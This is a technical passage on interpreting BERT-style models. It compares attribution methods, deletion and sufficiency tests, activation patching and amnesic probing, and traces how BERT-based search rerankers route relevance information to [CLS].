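Rollout, DecompX and this form of LRP also hold the attention weights constant, so they give a word no credit for changing where other words attend. In "not good", suppose "not" works mainly by making [CLS] attend to a different token. These three methods would credit that token, whereas integrated gradients would include the effect of "not" because the attention weights change along the path.

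Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LRP's scores depend on how a network is built, so two networks that give the same output for every input can get different explanations. Whether that is a flaw depends on the explanation's purpose. A person explaining a decision to a customer would want the explanations to match, while someone studying BERT's layers may care about how the network is built.

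### DiffMask: when a word can be dropped

Deleting words until the prediction changes seems a more direct way to find which ones matter. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) warn in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that this approach has a hindsight bias. They trained a small network to decide whether a list of digits has more 8s than 1s. The shortest list that gives the same answer is a single 8, so the deletion method marks only that digit as important, although the network must have counted both 8s and 1s to be right more than 99% of the time.

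Their alternative, DiffMask, trains a small classifier for each layer that predicts from the hidden states which input tokens are unnecessary. If the classifier at any layer up to $\ell$ votes to drop token $i$, a learned baseline vector $b$ replaces it, and BERT runs again from the start:

$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}, \qquad \hat x_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

Training minimises the number of tokens kept while holding the new output $\hat y$ close to the original $y$:

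$$\min_{\phi,\, b} \sum_x \sum_i \mathbf 1[z_i \neq 0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(y \,\Vert\, \hat y) \le m$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the classifiers' parameters, $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, and $m$ is the largest difference allowed. The classifiers learn from many examples and receive only the hidden states computed so far, so they can't search each sentence for a deletion that just happens to keep the outputs close.

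In a 12-layer sentiment model, DiffMask dropped determiners, punctuation and pronouns at the start and kept adjectives and nouns. It kept strongly positive or negative words longest. Masking 46.3% of the input tokens left the F1 score nearly unchanged, at 38.3% compared with 37.9%.

De Cao and colleagues applied DiffMask to a 24-layer BERT-large for question answering. The model could do without conjunctions from layer 0 and prepositions from about layer 1, but DiffMask usually kept proper nouns until after layer 14. For a question about where the Broncos practised, the passage also mentioned the hotel where they stayed, the Santa Clara Marriott, and DiffMask could discard it only at layers 13 to 16. When the model got an answer wrong, DiffMask still kept the tokens of the right answer about 60% of the time, which suggests that the right answer was still a candidate.

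"Dropped at layer 14" means that a classifier could identify the word as unnecessary from the hidden states up to layer 14. It doesn't mean that BERT used the word until then and ignored it afterwards. Because a single vote removes a token for good, the number of tokens kept can't increase with depth.

A second version of DiffMask replaces hidden states instead of input tokens, and continues the run from that layer. The sentiment model makes the same prediction without [SEP] as an input, but the hidden states of [SEP] are among the last that can be replaced. De Cao and colleagues suggest that [SEP] gathers information from the sentence. Another possible explanation, based on the attention studies, is that many heads put surplus attention on [SEP], and replacing its vector would send that attention elsewhere. Substituting the average [SEP] vector from other sentences would help decide between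 these explanations. If the prediction stays the same, it requires a vector at that position to absorb attention, but not a summary of this sentence.

### Deletion and sufficiency tests

The usual way to check an explanation is to remove the tokens it ranks highest, $r$, and see how far the probability of the predicted label falls. The opposite test keeps only those tokens:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid r)$$

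If the predicted class has a probability of 0.90 with the full text, 0.40 without the top tokens and 0.85 with the top tokens alone, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) swaps the two names, so a write-up should include the formulas.

These tests are disputed. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may drop because the altered input is unlike anything the network saw in training. Replacing words with [MASK] reduces this problem for BERT but doesn't eliminate it, and may favour methods that use [MASK] as their baseline.

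Interactions between words can also make integrated gradients score poorly on tests based on single deletions, even when its attributions aren't wrong. In the example $f = x_1 x_2$, setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, while integrated gradients gives each input 3. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either one may change nothing, even if integrated gradients gives both words credit.

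A sufficiency test can also give high scores to explanations affected by the hindsight bias. When De Cao and colleagues searched for the smallest input that preserved a SQuAD answer, they were left with little more than the answer, without the question. An explanation that highlighted only those words would score almost perfectly without showing how the model chose them.

One response is to train a new model on only the highlighted tokens, so that short inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. *DecompX* includes this test, and it changes some rankings. Integrated gradients beat gradient × input in every column of the masking table, but models retrained on the tokens that integrated gradients highlighted did worse on film reviews (64.56% against 67.20%) and sentence inference (73.94% against 76.05%). Retraining shows whether the highlighted tokens are informative, but the original model may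 have relied on others.

### Random weights and agreement between methods

An explanation should change if the model's learned weights do, which can be tested by randomizing the weights and computing the scores again. If the heat map looks much the same, it reflects the input or the architecture more than anything the model learned.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies both this check and a deletion test to networks that plan delivery routes. Disturbing the top-ranked stop changed the trained networks' next decision about half the time. For one encoder, this was only about 1.7 times as often as with random weights, while for the graph-based encoders it was at least 3.5 times as often. The deletion test alone would not have shown how much of the first encoder's result came from its architecture. The experiment needs repeating on BERT, whose residual connections keep each token's own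 vector prominent even before training.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems. In the same study, gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT differed by at most 0.02 in how often their top choice changed the decision, but they highlighted different kinds of features. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties.

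Some disagreements between attribution methods have no right answer. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ determines the output along the whole path. Shapley values give each input half the credit because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method is somewhat subjective. Two methods can also agree because they make the same assumption, as LRP and DecompX do about attention weights.

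Recent comparisons on encoder models haven't settled which method to use. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports that its own method does best in deletion tests on BERT-base, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. But on the last two models it was compared only with raw attention, rollout and three activation-based methods, not with integrated gradients or DecompX. *Explanation Bias is a Product* looks for attribution methods that favour certain words or positions. It suggests that ModernBERT's rotary positions may reduce such a bias, but that its more varied training data could either strengthen or weaken preferences for words. It also cautions that faithfulness scores may be hard to interpret when a model performs poorly, because the model may not rely on any particular signal.

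A stronger check uses a case where the answer is known. An investigator can add a rare token to the training texts of one label, fine-tune BERT until it relies on that token, and see whether the explanation ranks it first. De Cao and colleagues did something similar with their digit counter, whose hidden states they could inspect directly. They argued that every 8 and 1 should get equal credit. On a measure where 0 is a perfect match to that standard, DiffMask scored 0.00, while integrated gradients and exact deletion both scored 0.27. These scores depend on the choice of equal credit, however. Integrated gradients could reasonably give the 8s and the 1s opposite signs, because they push the answer in opposite directions.

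## Removing and replacing parts to test cause

A planted token tests whether an explanation identifies the right word, but not which heads or layers carried that word's influence to the prediction. To find those, an investigator has to intervene in the model, and the result depends on what they change, what they replace it with and how they measure the effect.

### Choosing the replacement and the measure

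An intervention can target one token's vector at one layer, a head's output, a feed-forward detector, a whole layer, or one direction within a vector. Intervening on a smaller target gives more specific results, but the rest of the model can more easily compensate for its loss.

Removing a part's output also means choosing values to replace it, because the next block takes 768 numbers for every token. In an invented example, a head helps BERT predict "do" or "does". It writes 11 when the subject is plural and 9 when it is singular, and a fixed offset elsewhere subtracts 10. The total is 1 for plural subjects, which gives "do", and −1 for singular ones, which gives "does". The table shows the results of different replacements for a sentence with a plural subject.

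| Replacement for the head's output | Head's output | Total | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −11 |
| Average over many sentences | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Output from a singular sentence | 9 | −1 | −2 |

Zeroing makes the head look eleven times as important as averaging does, because it also removes the constant 10 that the offset cancels. Averaging removes only what varies between sentences. Substituting the head's output from a singular sentence gives the most specific test, since it should turn "do" into "does" if the head carries the subject's number. Random noise is harder to interpret than any of these, because the damage depends on how much noise the investigator adds. Zeroing is still common, and Liu and colleagues used it in their magnet ablations, for example.

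A backup component causes the opposite error. Suppose head A writes 3 for a plural subject, and a later head B adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 3. Normally A writes 3 and B writes 0. If we remove A, B writes 3 and the total stays the same. If we remove only B, the total also stays the same. Testing one head at a time would therefore make both look unimportant, although removing both brings the total to 0. If we remove A while holding B at its normal output of 0, the total drops to 0, which shows that A produces the 3 in an ordinary run.

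The choice of measure can also hide an effect. If the logit for "do" leads by 5, its probability against "does" is 99.3%, and cutting the lead to 4 lowers that probability by only about one percentage point. Cutting the lead from 0 to −1 lowers it by 23 percentage points. The difference between the two logits falls by 1 in both cases. Accuracy and ranking scores show whether the answer changed, but not smaller effects.

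### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. It suits pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne" and the same sentence with "picture".

1. Run the plural sentence and save its hidden states.
2. Run the singular sentence and record $d$, the logit of "do" minus the logit of "does".
3. Run the singular sentence again, but overwrite one token's vector at one layer with the saved vector from the same position.
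4. Compute how much of the gap between the two sentences the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{singular}}}{d_{\text{plural}} - d_{\text{singular}}}$$

If $d$ is 4 for the plural sentence, −4 for the singular one and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8, or 75%.

Some results are known in advance and can be used to check the code. At layer 0, the two inputs differ only in the noun's row, so patching that row must give 100% recovery. At layer 12, only the [MASK] row reaches the prediction head, so patching [MASK] gives 100% recovery and patching the noun gives none. In between, recovery from patching the noun falls and recovery from patching [MASK] rises. The layers where this happens are the ones to search for attention heads that move the information. Both sentences need the same number of tokens. The method finds only what carries the difference between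 the sentences, not what carries information they share, such as the need for a verb.

Path patching is more selective, because it passes the changed output only to chosen later components. Lu and colleagues used it on their MiniLM reranker. Vast and colleagues think patching takes too much computation for a study of several models and many datasets. They also warn that a gradient-based approximation, which takes less computation, can miss important components.

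### Erasing a property from the hidden states

Patching needs matched pairs, which are hard to construct for something as general as part of speech. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead erase whatever a linear probe can use to predict a property, and then check whether BERT's word predictions suffer. They train a linear classifier for the property and remove its direction $w$ from every hidden state $z$:

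$$z' = z - \frac{w \cdot z}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $w = (1, 0)$, the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the classifier gives every token the same score. Another direction may still reveal the property, so the method trains a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeats the process until the new classifier's accuracy is at most one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label.

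The table shows their results for uncased BERT-base with the words visible in the input. They edited the final hidden states and passed them to the word-prediction layer, which predicted the correct word about 94% of the time before any edit. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy, property erased (%) | Word accuracy, random directions removed (%) |
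|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entity types | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is easy to decode but unimportant for the prediction. The probe beats always guessing the most common label by about 25 points, yet removing the information raises word accuracy very slightly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end.

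The random control is essential here because the properties whose erasure did the most damage also took the most directions to erase. For grammatical links, erasing left only 30 of 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much harm. The gap between the last two columns is much more convincing for parts of speech. It would be more convincing still if the hidden states varied as much along the control directions as along the erased ones, since random directions may carry less information.

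Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance. The rank correlation is about 0.09 in magnitude, but it uses raw accuracies, and guessing the most common label gives 86% for entity types. Ranking the properties by the probe's gain over that guess gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word accuracy. Six properties are too few to trust either number. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence than the correlation that a probe can't show whether BERT uses a property.

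With the words masked, BERT's accuracy starts at about 57%. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowers it to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random directions. Erasing phrase ends lowers it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random directions, so phrase boundaries seem to matter a little when BERT has to predict a word it can't see. The masked result for grammatical links is uninformative because the procedure called for removing 820 directions from a space that has only 768, and accuracy was 4.67% with both the real and the random directions.

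Erasing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on masked determiners from 82.3% to 16.6%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. In 12,700 cases where the right answer was a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times after. General damage could lower accuracy, but these errors are what we would expect if BERT had lost part-of-speech information.

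Elazar and colleagues then erased properties at intermediate layers and let the remaining layers run. When the words were visible and they erased parts of speech in one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers apparently recovered the part of speech, which is plausible because a linear erasure leaves much of the word's identity in place. Erasing it at layer 11 harmed word predictions most, with a drop 41 points larger than from erasing random directions. With masked words, erasure had the largest effect at layer 12 and around layer 3.

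They take these peaks to show which layers process a property. But, as with probes, the information may have formed in an earlier layer, and a late erasure leaves fewer layers to compensate for it.

### Changing a property instead of erasing it

A hidden state without any part of speech may be unlike anything BERT normally produces. A counterfactual edit avoids this by changing the property's value. For a linear probe with direction $w$ and offset $c$, the edit reflects the hidden state across the probe's decision boundary:

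$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w \cdot z + c}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

With $w = (1, 0)$ and $c = 0$, the vector (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4), and only the first coordinate changes. If the probe classified the original vector as plural, it classifies the new one as singular with the same confidence.

Moving a vector toward the singular along a probe's number direction is a more specific test than erasing that direction. If BERT uses the direction for number, "does" should become more likely relative to "do", whereas almost any damage can lower accuracy. Moving the vector equally far along a random direction provides a control. If moving it along the probe's direction doesn't change the prediction, BERT may not use the property at that point, or it may read the property from a different direction than the probe does.

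### A complete case: three search rerankers

Vast and colleagues combined attribution with interventions to trace how BERT-based rerankers judge whether a document answers a query. The input is [CLS], the query, [SEP], the document and a final [SEP]. The score comes from the final layer's [CLS] vector. NDCG@10 in the table is the average over ten datasets.

| Ranking method | Parameters | Layers | NDCG@10 |
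|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 33 million | 12 | 0.53 |
| MonoBERT-base | 110 million | 12 | 0.52 |
| MonoBERT-large | 340 million | 24 | 0.52 |
| BM25 | | | 0.41 |
| Random order | | | 0.18 |

All three rerankers were trained on MS MARCO, which is also the source of four of the datasets, with 226 queries in total. The other six datasets cover finance, biomedicine, news and general questions. On BioASQ, one of the biomedical sets, BM25 scores 0.52 and beats all three rerankers, so an explanation of how they recognise relevance there describes models that do it fairly poorly.

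**Conductance.** Vast and colleagues explained the difference in score between a relevant and an irrelevant document, using [PAD] tokens to build the baseline. They computed conductance for the attention weights and feed-forward detectors, and kept the top 1%. Attention heads were overrepresented in that 1%, and no single layer stood out. They divided the input into five parts ([CLS], query, first [SEP], document, second [SEP]) to see which parts the heads connect, which gives 25 possible routes per head.

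**Information bottleneck.** This method learns which routes the model can do without. Each route in each head gets a mask value $\mu$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its attention weights. Training adjusts the parameters $\alpha$ behind the masks to keep the scores close to the originals while closing as many routes as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{N}\lVert z - z_\mu \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum \sigma(\alpha)$$

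Here $z$ holds the $N$ original scores, $z_\mu$ holds the scores with the masks in place, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each open route. The final masks kept about 9% of the routes in MiniLM (about 320 of 3,600), 15% in MonoBERT-base and 21% in MonoBERT-large. No dataset showed a statistically significant loss, but NDCG@10 fell by 0.01 to 0.03 in all 12 comparisons on the MS MARCO datasets, so the masks probably reduce ranking quality slightly. The masks show only that the remaining routes are enough for similar performance, and the unmasked model may still use many of the others.

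The attention-blocking ablations set the attention weights on chosen routes to zero in every head, from layer 1 up to a chosen layer, and the model then ranked the documents again.

### The route to [CLS]

The conductance scores and the masks show much the same flow of information. In the early and middle layers, query and document tokens attend to tokens in both texts. Later, information flows most strongly into the query tokens, at layers 9 and 10 in MiniLM and layers 10 and 11 in MonoBERT-base. In the last few layers, information flows to [CLS], mostly from the query tokens in MiniLM and from both texts in the MonoBERT models.

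Attention blocking strongly supports the last step. When Vast and colleagues stopped [CLS] from attending to any token, including itself, the rankings held up until the block reached the last few layers, especially in the two 12-layer models. Without attention, the [CLS] vector is identical for every text, so any information about the text in the final score must have reached [CLS] after the block ended.

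The experiment can't show that [CLS] holds nothing about relevance in earlier layers. Vast and colleagues also applied each model's final classifier to the [CLS] vector at every layer. Relevant and irrelevant documents began to separate only after layer 8 in MiniLM and layer 19 in MonoBERT-large, but from around layer 4 in MonoBERT-base. These readings may be unreliable, like raw readings of the masked-word head at intermediate layers. If they are right, MonoBERT-base normally collects relevance information in [CLS] early and can collect it again later when the early route is blocked, much like a backup head. Blocking the routes into [CLS] only in the last layers would show how much the model can do with the early information alone.

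The evidence for the middle step, in which relevance gathers in the query tokens, is weaker. It comes from conductance and the learned masks, and no reported ablation blocks the route from the document to [CLS] while leaving the route from the query open. A direct test would block each route in turn in the last layers. If relevance does gather in the query tokens, blocking the route from the query should do far more damage than blocking the route from the document.

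Conductance scores for attention weights need particular care. In the MonoBERT models, some attention routes into [SEP] ranked among the most important, although the feed-forward detectors at [SEP] scored low. Vast and colleagues conclude that these routes matter because they absorb surplus attention, and that a high conductance score doesn't always mean a component carries information about relevance.

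### A leak in the ablations

Vast and colleagues restricted [CLS] to attending only to itself in every layer of MiniLM, and the model surprisingly kept around 80% of its ranking performance.

They attribute this to a leak. Their blocks set attention weights to zero after the softmax, when the blocked tokens have already influenced the remaining weights. Suppose the attention weight from [CLS] to itself is 0.2 with one document and 0.6 with another. Zeroing all the other weights leaves these two unchanged, so [CLS] still receives a signal that differs between the documents. Setting the blocked tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax would make the weight 1 in both cases. The airtight block on [CLS] confirms this explanation, because closing this one remaining route as well brought the ranking down to random.

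The 80% also overstates how much performance MiniLM kept. A random ranking already achieves about a third of the models' NDCG@10, so MiniLM kept roughly 70% of its advantage over chance.

The same leak affects any block that leaves some of a token's attention weights open. For example, Vast and colleagues stopped query and document tokens from attending to any query or document token. Ranking on the MS MARCO datasets fell to random or below, which a leak can't explain. But the MonoBERT models kept part of their performance on the other datasets. Vast and colleagues suggest that these models match the two texts inside [CLS], but leaked information could also explain the result.

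### Does MiniLM look for irrelevance?

Vast and colleagues base their claim that MiniLM relies on signs of irrelevance partly on an experiment with attention weights. They switched off all attention except from [CLS] to itself and raised that weight from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.73 for MonoBERT-base, whose predicted probability did not rise steadily, and 0.14 for MonoBERT-large. They conclude that MiniLM treats a document as relevant unless [CLS] picks up evidence against it.

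I don't think the experiment can establish that. With all other attention off, the [CLS] vector no longer depends on the text, so the curve shows only the model's default score. Training a reranker to compare documents for the same query doesn't favor any particular default, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. MiniLM's training isn't described in its documentation, but Vast and colleagues believe it used a loss of this kind. A second MiniLM, trained on harder irrelevant documents, gave "relevant" at every weight, which suggests the default depends on the details of training.

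Their attention measurements are more relevant to the claim. Heads 4-9 and 10-10 in MiniLM (layer first, both counted from 1) attend more between the query and the document when the document is irrelevant, and they don't focus on identical words. Removing these heads would test whether they lower the scores of irrelevant documents. Vast and colleagues did not try this and describe the finding as preliminary.

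### Heads that match the query to the document

To find heads that detect matches, Vast and colleagues measured each query token's largest attention weight on any document token, and each document token's largest weight on any query token. They then compared these weights for relevant and randomly chosen documents. Some heads attended much more sharply when the document was relevant, and this held on every dataset, including those outside the training domain.

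Heads 5-10 and 8-10 in MiniLM, 4-1 and 5-4 in MonoBERT-base, and 12-14 and 16-14 in MonoBERT-large tend to connect identical words. Heads that connect different words tend to be in later layers, such as 10-3 in MiniLM and 18-10 in MonoBERT-large. Clark and colleagues found that head 5-4 in pretrained BERT-base links mentions of the same thing. If MonoBERT-base started from the same weights, fine-tuning may have repurposed this existing behaviour.

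A harder comparison used irrelevant documents that BM25 had ranked highly, which share many words with the query. In this comparison, the two matching heads in MonoBERT-large no longer stood out, so they seem to respond to shared words more than to relevance. The strongest heads in the smaller models were less affected by this change.

For MiniLM, there is separate evidence that such heads affect the score. Eight of the ten heads with the highest conductance are among the matching heads that Lu and colleagues identified with path patching, an intervention. No comparable test supports an effect on the score for the matching heads in the MonoBERT models. Head 5-4, one of the most distinctive in MonoBERT-base, isn't among that model's ten highest by conductance. Either the head matters less than its attention pattern suggests, or conductance underestimates its effect. Replacing the head's output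 with its average over many documents would be a simple test, provided no other head compensates.

### What changes outside the training domain

The overall route stayed much the same on the six unfamiliar datasets, but the components behind it were less stable in the MonoBERT models. Hardly any of their heads or detectors were in the top 1% for all six datasets. MiniLM used largely the same components throughout. Vast and colleagues suspect that MiniLM behaved more consistently because it was pretrained to imitate a larger model's attention patterns.

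On unfamiliar datasets, a linear method was also less accurate at separating the hidden states of relevant documents from those of irrelevant ones that BM25 had ranked highly, and it could separate them only in later layers. Vast and colleagues infer that rerankers rely more on words shared by the query and document when they model a subject poorly. The result is consistent with that, but it only describes what the hidden states contain. A direct test would replace the shared words with synonyms and compare the drop in score on familiar and unfamiliar datasets.

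### Comparison with the 2020 account

*An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking* (Zhan, Mao and colleagues, 2020) proposed an earlier version of this route. The table follows the later paper's summary of its findings.

| Question | Zhan and colleagues | Vast and colleagues | Basis of the later finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do the query and document exchange information? | After each has processed its own context | From the early layers on | Conductance and learned masks |
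| Which direction matters? | Document to query, with doubts about the reverse | Both | Conductance and learned masks |
| Where does relevance gather before the prediction? | In high-level representations | In the query tokens, then in [CLS] | Conductance and learned masks |
| When does [CLS] need information from the text? | [CLS] carries little relevance information in most layers | In the last few layers | Attention blocking |

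The two accounts agree most where an intervention supports the later one. They disagree most about the early layers, where the newer ablations don't help much. Blocking all attention among query and document tokens also stops the query from processing its own context, so we can't attribute the damage to the lost exchange between the two texts. High conductance shows that early exchange contributes to the score along the path from the baseline, but the model might still work without it.

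Zhan and colleagues had a more direct test. The code for *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking* includes options for masking the document from the query, the query from the document, or both. It applies these masks over 12 layers, the depth of BERT-base, although Vast and colleagues describe the model as MonoBERT-large, which has 24. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different models. Running the three masks on the newer rerankers, applied before the softmax, would show whether any of them depends on the early exchange between query and document.
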